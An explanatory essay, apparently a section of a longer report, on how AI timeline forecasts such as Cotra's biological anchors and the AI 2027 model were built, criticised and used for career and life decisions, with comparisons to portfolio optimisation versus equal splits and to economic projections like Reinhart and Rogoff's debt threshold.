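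The effect of doubt depends on what the person would believe if they gave up their model. Suppose their model has a constant yearly chance of arrival and a median wait of ten years, and they think it has a 30% chance of being worthless. If their fallback is a median wait of 30 years, the combined median is about 13 years away, and the chance of arrival within five years drops from 29% to 24%. If their fallback is a median wait of five years, the combined median is about eight years away, and the five-year chance rises to 36%. General doubt about the model doesn't determine which fallback to use. Yudkowsky did move his own dates slightly later, but for the specific reason that events had tended to take longer than he expected.

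The same reasoning applied to readers of Cotra's report. A student who distrusted it in 2021 had no general reason to think AI would come after 2052 rather than before. Alexander quotes a more specific criticism from Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who said the model was overconfident because it used single values for important inputs, such as how quickly algorithms improve, instead of a range. A range would have put more probability on very early arrival.

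### How people defended using the report

One reply was to keep the framework and replace the inputs, as Kokotajlo did when he entered his own probabilities for how much computation would be enough. A participant in the same discussion objected that this leaves the hardest part to intuition. Turning computing power into a date requires knowing how much of it AGI needs, and someone who knew that would be close to being able to build it. Kokotajlo's version still has this problem, but it lets others easily see where he used his own judgement and replace it with theirs.

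Karnofsky instead defended the forecast as a soft upper bound, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* and again in his reply to Yudkowsky. If developers could probably build transformative AI by brute force once they could afford the computation, then by that date they will have built it either that way or by some cheaper method. A paradigm shift would therefore make AI arrive sooner without invalidating the bound. Cotra had made a similar argument in the report. She expected her model to overstate the chance of arrival in the very short term, because developers would lack data and testing even if they could pay for the computation. She expected it to understate the chance of arrival by about 2075, because they would probably have found another route. She thought these and other distortions left her with a rough central estimate.

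The bound holds only if brute force works. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, and suspected that a scaled-up version of the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, the leading language model of the time. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design would probably work, given decades of further innovation. In the same essay, Yudkowsky conceded that if the report's figure meant nothing, he couldn't use it as a predictable overestimate. He objected that the method provided very little information about dates and, separately, that his own view of AI implied earlier dates than the report's.

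Karnofsky, whose own median was around 2060, also said that people who expected AI sooner for reasons unrelated to biology had no reason to change their minds. For someone with no model of their own, such as a student choosing a career, the report could still be a starting point. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay worried that most such people would look only at the default median, although in theory they could put in their own numbers.

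### Which inputs were wrong

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median was 2040, twelve years earlier than the 2020 report's. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, become more optimistic about training AI on short tasks, and seen faster progress than she expected.

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked that version against data from Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, and Alexander's review relies on his results. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and on the price of computation. They made a smaller mistake in ignoring the growing length of training runs, and a large one in assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more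 efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200%, so the computation needed halved every seven or eight months.

Cotra's estimate came mostly from a study of image-recognition models. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known early model, fell by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because she thought researchers would make faster progress on a narrow, well-defined test than on transformative AI. Later research suggested a faster rate, because by 2019 AlexNet's performance was easy to match and few improvements were left to find, while the most advanced models still had many. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

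Alexander reports that, with all the corrections, the effective computation available for training grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, while the forecasters had expected 3.6. If both rates are held constant, the faster growth shortens any wait by 46%. Davidson's wait of 23 years from 2020 falls to about 12, which gives 2032, close to the 2030 that Crox got by rerunning the full model. Cotra's 32 years fall to 17, which gives 2037.

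This favours explicit models, because anyone could find the weak input, and some people did. Alexander credits the blogger Nostalgebraist with warning readers about it, and Hobbhahn correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster. In the comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a reader asked Cotra about newer data suggesting that efficiency was doubling every year. A few weeks of research on one number could have moved the median by more than a decade. However, people who experimented with the model could easily miss how much that number mattered. In 2022, Alexander changed several inputs at once, including faster algorithmic progress, but his other changes more than offset it and the median moved later, to about 2065.

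The reviewers disagree about whether the error supports Yudkowsky's case. Alexander thinks that the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky described has not happened, and that progress has mostly been as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* counts test-time compute, in which a model does more computation while answering, as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. A commenter there replied that this soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it changes the long-term trend much less than it seems to. The first transformative system may not exist yet, so nobody can tell whether Cotra's inputs describe it.

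The same essay concludes that Yudkowsky's forecast was much better than Cotra's, and that her report probably made the policies of effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers) worse. Yudkowsky was right about the direction of her error, but "well before 2050" covers so many outcomes that it was much less likely to be wrong than a full distribution. Whether the report made those policies worse depends on what effective altruists would have done without it. The report would have led someone who already shared Yudkowsky's urgency to act later, and someone who expected AI in 2100 or never to act sooner.

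### What a student in 2021 would have done

Consider a student at the end of 2021 who is about to start a six-year PhD and expects to do half of a full researcher's useful work during it. With Cotra's median wait of 30 years, the degree is worthwhile under the formula for PhDs if it raises their later output by at least 7%. With a median of 2030, Kokotajlo's current figure, the threshold is 29%. A student who expected a gain between 7% and 29% would have started the PhD using Cotra's median but not Kokotajlo's. Judged by the 2030 median, using Cotra's would have reduced the expected value of their work by at most about 14%, or 28% if they produced nothing useful during the PhD.

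The date matters much more for slower work. Suppose the student is considering a theory that will take 20 years to develop and will be worthless if AI arrives first. Interpolating in Cotra's distribution gives about a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2041, so the theory would have to be worth 1.4 times as much as a quick project to justify the risk. Kokotajlo's current distribution puts that chance above 76%, so the theory would have to be worth more than four times as much. If the student relied on Cotra's median and chose a theory worth 1.5 times as much as the quick project, its expected value on Kokotajlo's figures would be at most 0.36 times that of the quick project.

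A student who answers "I don't know" still has to choose what to do. Yudkowsky's essay gives no careers advice, but its policy of expecting two years' warning at most rules out plans that produce nothing until they are complete. The student could still do a PhD if its early papers were useful or if they could leave quickly for a job, and they could work on the theory if other people could use the unfinished parts. The policy would have protected them from the error in Cotra's median. But if transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2080, a student who turned down the theory for the quick project will have given up a third of the value they could have had.

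The policy works better when someone spells out what to do in each case. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* recalled being asked in 2015 to estimate the size of the market for carbon-fibre car parts ten years later. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than a thousand. The commenter persuaded their bosses that no single figure would help anyone make a decision, explained why in the introduction, and gave readers a flowchart of possible developments and how to respond to each.

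The student could also have got a better answer from Cotra's report by ignoring the median. Her 10% chance by 2031 was too low by the standards of current forecasts, but high enough to justify checking each year whether the plan still made sense. Many readers probably took the median to mean they had decades. The first reply to Stein-Perlman's (2022) post announcing Cotra's revision, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, asked him to add the 15% chance by 2030 to the title, so that nobody would think they were safe until 2040.

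## The AI 2027 forecast and the people who acted on it

In 2025 a forecast with far earlier dates set off a dispute like the one over Cotra's report, and this time one critic also complained that people were changing their lives because of it. The forecast was part of AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published that April. AI 2027 describes month by month how AI could become superintelligent in 2027 and then automate the whole economy within a year or two. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. The team supported the scenario with five research supplements, one of which forecast when AI would be able to take over coding.

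### How the model worked

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. This is defined as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers. The forecast assumes that no catastrophe, supply disruption or deliberate slowdown interferes.

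Their first method extends METR's measurements of time horizons. In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model, succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. They estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's figures of 7 months for 2019–2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onwards. Each of them then chose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose a month and a half, while Lifland chose ten years because METR's tests are easier than real work.

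The forecast uses two main shapes for the trend. On the exponential curve, every doubling takes 4.5 months. On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave each shape a 45% chance, while Jurkovic gave the exponential 50% and the superexponential 40%. Both left 10% for growth that slows down. The next table shows the wait from March 2025, calculated from their central estimates and a working year of 2,000 hours.

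| Shape of the trend | Wait for a horizon of 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Wait for a horizon of 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 45 months | 73 months |
| Superexponential | 29 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. That adds 28 months on the exponential curve but only 8 on the superexponential one, because the late doublings there take almost no time. The AI 2027 forecast then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and shortened the wait to account for AI speeding up AI research.

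Their second method, which they preferred, starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR designed. It extends the time horizon from there to tasks of about a month, then adds time for the other gaps between a benchmark and a real job, such as handling huge codebases and working without ready-made tests. Lifland's central estimates for these further gaps add up to 24.5 months of progress at the 2024 pace, and Jurkovic's to 16.6.

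Forecasters from the company FutureSearch used the same method, and *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains that they liked it because it breaks the question into parts to estimate separately. Their estimates for the same gaps add up to 62 months. Their median for a superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* expected even long lists of gaps to be too short, because people have usually discovered more gaps once AI crossed the first ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks had been much further from real work, although people did once think an AI would need general intelligence to play chess well.

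All three forecasters gave later dates when they allowed for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics. The adjusted medians were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch. A reader who took the 2027 in the title as the prediction was therefore planning for a date three years before Lifland's median.

### What titotal found

The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the code and objected most strongly to the superexponential curve, which received about 40% of the probability. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, then even infinitely many doublings take only

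$$4.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots) = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}.$$

The curve reaches an infinite horizon by the end of 2028 whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user had tested this by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model's most likely date for a superhuman coder stayed in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

In their *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and his colleagues said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. They think doublings get easier because the AI is more capable, and an AI with a nanosecond horizon is much less capable. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would then take about 160 years, so the absurd result no longer follows.

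This doesn't justify the figure of 10%, which the original model used in every simulation with no stated reason. The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months at 10%, 90 months at 5% and 30 months at 15%. But the caption of a graph on the AI 2027 website gave 15%. Lifland agreed that the graph was not representative of the model, although two of his colleagues had used versions of it online to compare the forecast with new results.

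The authors expect superexponential growth mainly because an AI better than people at every coding task would have no limit on its horizon. If such an AI is possible, growth must become faster than exponential at some point. They also think that skill at planning and correcting mistakes, which matters most in long tasks, carries over well from one long task to another. titotal doubted this, because AI learns from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones. The first argument seems sound, but it doesn't show when the acceleration would begin. The authors accept that growth could stay close to exponential until AI is nearly better than people at every coding task, though they think this less likely.

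titotal also found that the RE-Bench forecast never entered the simulation. The authors had fitted a curve to past scores, which predicted that AI would match the best people in 2026. The code instead used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. At first titotal called it a falsehood that the write-up left these dates out. He later found them in one of its tables, withdrew the charge and apologised. He still thought the write-up implied that the fitted curve fed the simulation, and the authors agreed to explain that they had adjusted its result.

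Another problem turned out to be a bug. In the model, AI tools made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and would make it 8.5 times as fast once there was a superhuman coder. The intended figure halfway between was 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. titotal had noticed that the model, run backwards, gave about 0.6 for 2022, as if that year's AI tools had slowed researchers down. Fixing the bug made Lifland's median about nine months later.

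titotal then drew six curves through METR's data. He endorsed none of them, and some fit only if you accept a reason for ignoring certain points, but METR had just 11 points. The dates in the table are when each curve reaches the two authors' thresholds.

| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's estimates | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
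| Exponential at the faster pace of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth that speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at a 10-hour horizon | Never | Never |

The authors said they liked this part of the critique and agreed that people can draw many different lines through the data. They disagreed with titotal about what someone should do next.

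### Who acted on the forecast

titotal was most opposed to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them", which he said he had seen happen. He advised readers to prefer plans that survive extreme uncertainty about AI and to avoid actions that could go badly wrong if the forecast did.

He gave no examples. The AI governance writer who argued that policy careers are hard to hedge searched quickly and found people who had moved into AI safety, who were spending less and saving more, or who were delaying children, a PhD or a house purchase. Others had donated to alignment organisations and put off saving. The writer also knew people in governance who had considered short timelines in their career decisions, but as far as the writer knew, none had relied on AI 2027 alone.

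This is weak evidence about the forecast's influence, because it includes no numbers and people who change their lives because of AI have usually read more than one forecast. It does show that some people made such changes, and whether they were right doesn't depend on how many there were.

### "Which better model should I use?"

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo within hours. They paid titotal $500 for the mistakes he had found, but maintained that theirs was the "least bad" timelines model available and challenged others to do better. Because they had published the model, readers could see where the dates came from and titotal could criticise them.

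Ben West, a reader, then asked which less shoddy model he should base his life decisions on. titotal had refused to offer one, saying that his own would probably be very shaky too. West argued that someone who rejects AI 2027 still has to make decisions, and will make them using some other picture of the future. Another reader objected, with examples from economics, that a formal model can be worse than no model. West answered that he counted intuition as a model too and that it deserved no special status, though he accepted that it might turn out better than AI 2027.

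Gregory Lewis gave the most useful answer. He argued that anyone who uses models to decide should build a wide range of them, including some in which progress slows or stops, and give AI 2027 very little weight.

titotal's six curves can serve as a small collection of this kind. As an example with invented weights, suppose someone gives 5% to the first two curves together, 15% to the faster exponential, 20% to gradual acceleration, 30% to METR's long-run trend and 30% to levelling off. The chance of reaching Lifland's threshold by the end of 2031 is then 40%. If a slow project would finish at that time and be worthless if a superhuman coder came first, it has to be worth 1.7 times as much as a quick one. If the person instead gives the first two curves 40%, roughly the weight that the authors gave to superexponential growth, and shrinks the others in proportion, the chance rises to 62% and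 the project has to be worth 2.6 times as much.

So the disagreement over the superexponential curve matters for projects worth between 1.7 and 2.6 times the alternative. Giving the first two curves no weight lowers the chance only to 37%, so someone who rejects AI 2027 entirely can still have good reason to worry about finishing late.

But nobody has data that would determine the weights. Anthony DiGiovanni, another commenter, thought this made any exact probability arbitrary. He preferred to keep a range, and said that if the better option depends on where in the range the probability falls, a person has no reason to prefer either. In the example, that would apply to a project that is worth twice the alternative and breaks even at 50%. Greenblatt replied that acting on best estimates leads to better results on average, and that a range wide enough to include every plausible belief would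 run from almost 0 to almost 1. If he is right about the range, DiGiovanni's rule would give people no reason to prefer any option in nearly every choice in this report.

Lifland agreed with Lewis and titotal that people shouldn't take actions that would be disastrous if AI came late. But he said it was hard to plan for extreme uncertainty without at least a vague idea of how likely each possibility was, and he noticed that titotal hadn't given a probability for AGI by 2030.

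### Whether doing nothing is also a bet

The governance writer also argued that someone who ignores the forecast and stays in their job is relying on a rule such as "staying put is usually right", which might work badly during a technological upheaval. The writer thought that most people were doing too little about AI, and that titotal had criticised the few who were doing too much.

The AI Futures Project's longer reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, makes a similar argument about law school, which is expensive at the start and pays off over a career. You might estimate a 10% chance that AGI arrives while you are a student and decide that this is low enough to go. If you refuse to estimate, you still act as if AGI were far away when you ignore it as speculative, or as if it could be close when you avoid all expensive commitments. Lifland added that "extreme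 uncertainty" could mean an equal chance in each of the next 1,000 years, which would make the chance during a three-year law degree 0.3%. It could also mean giving some weight to people at AI companies who expect AGI soon, which would make the chance much higher.

This is correct, and it means that a person who stays in their job needs a reason too. But it doesn't show that AI 2027 improves the decision. A reader who would have guessed 10% for the next three years, and raises this to 50% after seeing the model, is better off only if 50% is closer to what the evidence supports. Lifland thinks intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone, which is plausible for someone who knows the model's weaknesses but less so for a reader who has seen only the graphs.

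Doing nothing also often leaves more options open than most other bets do. A student who stays at university this term can still leave next term. The governance writer argued instead that wrongly ignoring an early arrival is the worse mistake, because people who make it lose their chance to prepare, while most people who wrongly expect an early arrival can recover. Whether they can recover depends on what they did in response to that expectation.

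### Which changes people can undo

The governance writer thought all the changes on the list were reasonable hedges and that none would do irreversible damage. That seems right for some of them but too generous for others.

Saving more is the easiest choice to undo, because the person still has the money. Putting off a PhD is also fairly safe. Someone who delays buying a house can buy one in a few years, though perhaps at a higher price.

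Moving into AI safety usually leaves a person with skills they can use elsewhere, particularly in software. People lose more in professions where leaving means giving up a licence or a training place. The writer imagined a talented computer science student who drops out to work at a non-profit, and thought she would be fine. She probably would be if her university let her come back, so it makes sense to ask for a leave of absence before withdrawing. If the university wouldn't take her back, she would be giving up more than the job requires.

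People can't get donations back, and they can only partly make up for saving they put off. Someone who plans to save the same amount every year for 40 years at a 5% return, but skips the first three, ends up with about 16% less, though they can compensate by saving more later.

Delaying children is the hardest choice to judge. A delay of two or three years will usually make little difference to someone of 25, but it may determine whether a woman of 38 can have a child. The writer called a few years' delay a fair hedge without mentioning age, but a person whose delay could become permanent needs much better evidence than this model provided.

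A person considering a change that is easy to undo needs to know only that the probability of early arrival isn't negligible, and nearly all of titotal's curves show that. The exact probability matters much more for changes that are hard to undo, and it differs across the six curves.

### How the forecast has fared

The authors revised the model soon after publishing it. In May 2025 Lifland's median moved from 2027 to 2029 on the first method and from 2028 to 2030 on the second. They later calculated the combined effect of fixing every problem that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out and making a few small improvements of their own. On the first method, these changes moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and reduced the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

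Kokotajlo also changed his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication, according to thezvi's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, although Lifland attributed much of the change to the timelines model. In December 2025 the team released a new model, and newspapers reported that the forecasters had moved the predicted date of the danger back. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the errors in these reports, including a comparison of the old most likely year with new medians, which made the change look bigger than it was.

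The forecasts shortened soon after those reports. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. They define an automated coder as AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. In August the team's forecasts shortened slightly again.

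The team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events are moving 70–90% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, about 23 months after publication. At 70–90% of that pace, it would arrive after 26 to 33 months, between the middle and the end of 2027. But the team is grading its own work, and the scenario's period of greatly accelerated AI research is still to come. If that acceleration doesn't happen, events will fall further behind the scenario.

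METR's measurements offer a more independent check, but the comparison should use its 80% figures, because titotal's curves use the horizon at 80% success. METR's headline figures use 50%, which gives longer horizons for the same model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, growth at that rate would reach Jurkovic's threshold in autumn 2028 and Lifland's in late 2030. Both dates fall between those given by titotal's faster exponential and his gradually accelerating curve.

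The first two curves have already missed, because by Jurkovic's threshold they put a superhuman coder in 2026, no later than the middle of the year, and the authors still expect one in the future. METR's long-run trend, with a doubling time of about seven months, was too slow. In January 2026 titotal commented that METR's exponential had held up for nearly a year and that AI 2027's superexponential had not. The evidence at that point could hardly have settled the shape of the trend so clearly. If both curves start at 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months, ignoring any speed-up from AI doing research, the exponential reaches 70 minutes after ten months and the superexponential reaches 78. After three years, the exponential reaches 64 hours and the superexponential about five working years.

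METR may not be able to measure the difference when it becomes large. It says its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and the best models reached that level at 50% success in spring 2026. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. One commenter under titotal's critique thought the main disagreement was over what a one-year horizon would mean, since transformative AI might then be close or still 20 years away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly says that Lifland and the company Mechanize disagree about timelines largely because they disagree about how much can be learned from benchmark results.

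### A good model or a good date

If a superhuman coder arrives in late 2027 or 2028, AI 2027 will have been roughly right about the date, and people will say so. But its forecasting model could still have been a poor reason to expect that date.

The 2027 date didn't originally come from the published model. One author later explained that the team initially set the scenario in 2027 because that year was the author's median, based on general arguments and a crude early version of the second method. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team had tried to choose the timeline it thought most likely, but left open whether that meant the median or the most likely year. The team built the more detailed model while writing, and the model then influenced their views.

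The forecast's starting doubling time of 4.5 months was a judgement between two conflicting measurements, but it is close to the 4.2 months measured since. After the authors fixed the bug, the superexponential curve matched past data much better, though they admit this was lucky because they hadn't checked it against past data before publishing. The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last is still an untested guess. When a reader removed the equivalent assumption from the December 2025 model, the date for an automated coder moved to 2042.

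These flaws were large enough to change decisions in 2025. If the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 is 55%, a project that finishes then and is worthless if the coder arrives first must be worth 2.2 times as much as a quick project to justify choosing it. At the corrected 30%, the threshold falls to 1.4 times. Someone who gave up a project worth twice the alternative because of the original figure made a mistake on the evidence available, even if a superhuman coder does arrive in December 2027.

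A weaker claim, that the chance by the end of 2027 was roughly 10%, had much better support. Lifland's updated model put it above 10% even without superexponential growth. FutureSearch, with a median of 2033, gave about 10% by some point in that year, while the forecaster Peter Wildeford gave less than 10% using METR's data. A person who accepted roughly 10% had enough reason to ask for a leave of absence or keep some savings, whichever curve they preferred. Abandoning the same project at 10% would have been justified only if the quick alternative was worth at least 90% as much.

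## Outside AI: when estimated numbers led to worse choices than simple rules

In the dispute over AI 2027, one reader argued that a formal model can be worse than none, thinking of a forecast of Soviet growth and a warning about government debt. In both cases, it is hard to tell what people would have done without the model. Investment offers a better test because researchers can apply a rule that relies on estimates and a rule that uses none to the same past returns, and see which would have done better.

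### Optimised portfolios and the equal split

In 1952 Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among assets for an investor who cares only about the average return and how much it varies. The calculation requires each asset's expected return, its volatility (how widely its returns vary) and its correlation with every other asset. Nobody knows these numbers, so investors usually estimate them from past returns. The simplest alternative, known as 1/N, needs no estimates and puts the same amount into each of $N$ assets.

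In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared the equal split with 14 models on seven datasets. One model was Markowitz's calculation with unadjusted past averages as inputs. Most of the others tried to limit the damage from bad estimates, for example by moving them towards an average, ignoring the estimated returns or banning short sales (bets that an asset will fall). The datasets included American industries, national stock markets, and shares grouped by company size and valuation. Each month, the researchers estimated the inputs from the previous ten years of data, chose a portfolio and recorded its return the next month.

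They judged the models by Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility. They also compared how much trading each model needed and what risk-free return an investor would accept instead of its portfolio. None of the 14 models was consistently better than the equal split.

An earlier draft, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal's *1/N* (2006), shows how much errors in the estimates reduced performance. Among sectors of the American stock market, the best portfolio in hindsight had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38, twice the equal split's 0.19. Markowitz's calculation, using only the data available at the time, achieved 0.08. The authors meant the equal split as a benchmark that any more sophisticated method should have to beat, not as a recommendation to investors.

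They also calculated how much data Markowitz's method needs before it can be expected to beat an equal split. For portfolios with properties typical of American shares, it needs about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Investors usually have five or ten years of data. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* (Yuan and Zhou, 2024) derives similar figures of 3,205 and 6,410 months from its own theory, assuming that the equal split achieves 85% of the best possible Sharpe ratio and that the best portfolio is about as good as the S&P 500 index.

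The draft also has a simpler result for an investor who knows the volatilities and correlations and has to estimate only the returns. If $S_*$ is the monthly Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio and $S_e$ that of the equal split, optimising is better on average once the number of months of data exceeds

$$M = \frac{N}{S_*^2 - S_e^2}.$$

With 25 assets and Sharpe ratios of 0.15 and 0.12, this break-even point is about 3,100 months. If the best portfolio's ratio were 0.30, it would be 331 months, or about 28 years. With three assets and the original ratios, it would be 370 months. The simple rule is therefore hard to beat when it is already close to the best choice and there are many numbers to estimate, but even rough estimates can improve on it when it is far from the best choice.

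### How an optimiser magnifies errors

The same draft gives an example with two assets. Both have a true expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and they rise and fall almost together, with a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio has half the money in each. But if the investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, Markowitz's calculation puts 635% of their money into it and pays for this by short-selling the second asset, in an amount equal to 535% of their money.

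When two assets have the same volatility, the share of the first is

$$w_1 = \frac12 + \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2(\mu_1+\mu_2)}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the estimated returns and $\rho$ is the correlation. The final fraction multiplies the effect of the error. It is 199 at a correlation of 0.99 but only 3 at a correlation of 0.5, where the same mistake would raise the first asset's share from 50% to just 59%. When two assets are nearly identical, the calculation treats a small difference in return as an almost riskless profit and bets heavily on it.

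The investor would expect this portfolio to return 14.4% a year, but its true expected return is still 8%, and its volatility has risen from 20% to 26%. An error of this size isn't unusual, because with ten years of data, the estimated difference in return between two such assets has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. In a larger portfolio, some estimates will be too high by chance, and the assets whose returns are most overestimated tend to get the most money.

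Partly discounting the estimates doesn't help much. If the investor moves both halfway towards their average, to 8.75% and 8.25%, the calculation still puts 343% into the first asset. Similarly, in the draft's tests, a method that moves estimated returns towards a common value did only slightly better than using the raw averages, because it still relied on them too much. A ban on short sales would limit the investor to putting 100% into the first asset, which would do almost no harm because the assets are interchangeable. In the real data too, portfolios with such a ban generally did better than those without one.

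### The reply: use better inputs

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) blamed the inputs. Their paper, *In Defense of Optimization*, argued that averages over short periods often give implausible expectations. For instance, after a decade in which shares lost money, an investor who relies on the average will expect them to keep losing money.

Turkington described their own tests in an article for Benefits Canada. They built more than 50,000 optimised portfolios from 13 datasets, without assuming any forecasting skill. In some tests they used no information about returns and chose the portfolio with the lowest volatility. In others they used average returns over long periods, such as 50 years. The optimised portfolios usually beat the equal split. According to Amanda White, who interviewed Page before publication, the paper called the equal split "a capitulation to cynicism".

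All three had ties to State Street Associates, which advises institutions on their portfolios, so they had a commercial interest in the answer. Their criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain the whole disagreement. In a restatement under the same title, Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) say the studies they challenged used five-year averages as forecasts, whereas DeMiguel and colleagues' main results used ten years. Several of the 14 models ignored estimated returns and still weren't consistently better than the equal split. Some of the difference probably comes from the choice of datasets. Knowing that shares usually return more than bonds helps an investor choose between shares and bonds, but not between two groups of shares.

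Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023 and again found that no model systematically beat the equal split. In 72 comparisons, though, the original models beat the equal split's Sharpe ratio by a statistically significant margin 19 times, compared with 5 in the 2009 study. Luck alone would produce about seven wins at the threshold they used. The number of wins fell to 8 when they estimated the inputs from five years of data instead of ten, and rose to 24 when they used all the data available at each date. This supports the complaint about short samples, although even the longest samples didn't produce a reliable winner.

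Someone can also rely on estimates only partly. Yuan and Zhou found that mixing the equal split with an estimated portfolio beats the equal split alone when there are few assets relative to the amount of data. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) reports that investors with even modest forecasting ability gain substantially from optimising. Someone using a forecast about AI therefore needs to know whether the forecaster has any such ability, which is harder to check for an AI forecaster than for an investor.

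### Soviet growth and the debt threshold

Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, for decades the leading American textbook on the subject, projected in its 1961 edition that Soviet output might overtake American output between 1984 and 1997. The 1980 edition gave a range of 2002–2012. The expected wait was 23 to 36 years in 1961 and still 22 to 32 years in 1980. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and its output had never come close to that of the United States.

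Projections like this are very sensitive to the difference between two growth rates. If one economy is half the size of another, and the larger one grows by 3% a year, the smaller one catches up in 24 years if it grows by 6% a year, 36 years at 5%, and 72 years at 4%. A modest overestimate of Soviet growth could therefore move the projected date by decades.

The textbook probably influenced what many students believed about central planning, but it is hard to connect the projection to any particular decision. American politicians worried about Soviet growth around 1960, but they also had CIA estimates, and they had military reasons for concern that didn't depend on which economy was larger. Nobody can say whether they would have chosen better if Samuelson had left the projection out.

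The second example had a clearer influence on policy. In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compared growth in 20 advanced economies at different levels of government debt. They reported that economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year when debt was above 90% of national income, but grew by 2.8% when it was between 60% and 90%. Many readers took 90% as a threshold that governments should avoid crossing.

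In 2013 Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin obtained the spreadsheet and found that average growth with debt above 90% of income should have been 2.2%. The best-known mistake, a formula that left out five countries, accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. The rest came mostly from missing years of data and from the weighting, which counted a single bad year in New Zealand as much as 19 years in Britain. After the corrections, growth with debt between 60% and 90% was 3.2%, so countries above the threshold still grew more slowly, but by 1 percentage point instead of 2.9. That gap doesn't show that debt slowed growth, since slow growth also raises debt as a share of income.

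Several politicians cited the result when arguing for lower deficits. George Osborne did so in a speech in early 2010, shortly before he became Britain's finance minister. Olli Rehn, the European commissioner for economic affairs, referred to the 90% figure, and Paul Ryan used the study to support his budget plan in the United States Congress. Its effect on government policy is disputed. Osborne and Ryan already wanted to restrain spending, and Greece had to make cuts because it could no longer borrow at an affordable rate. Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the spreadsheet error but defended their other choices and denied calling for rapid austerity.

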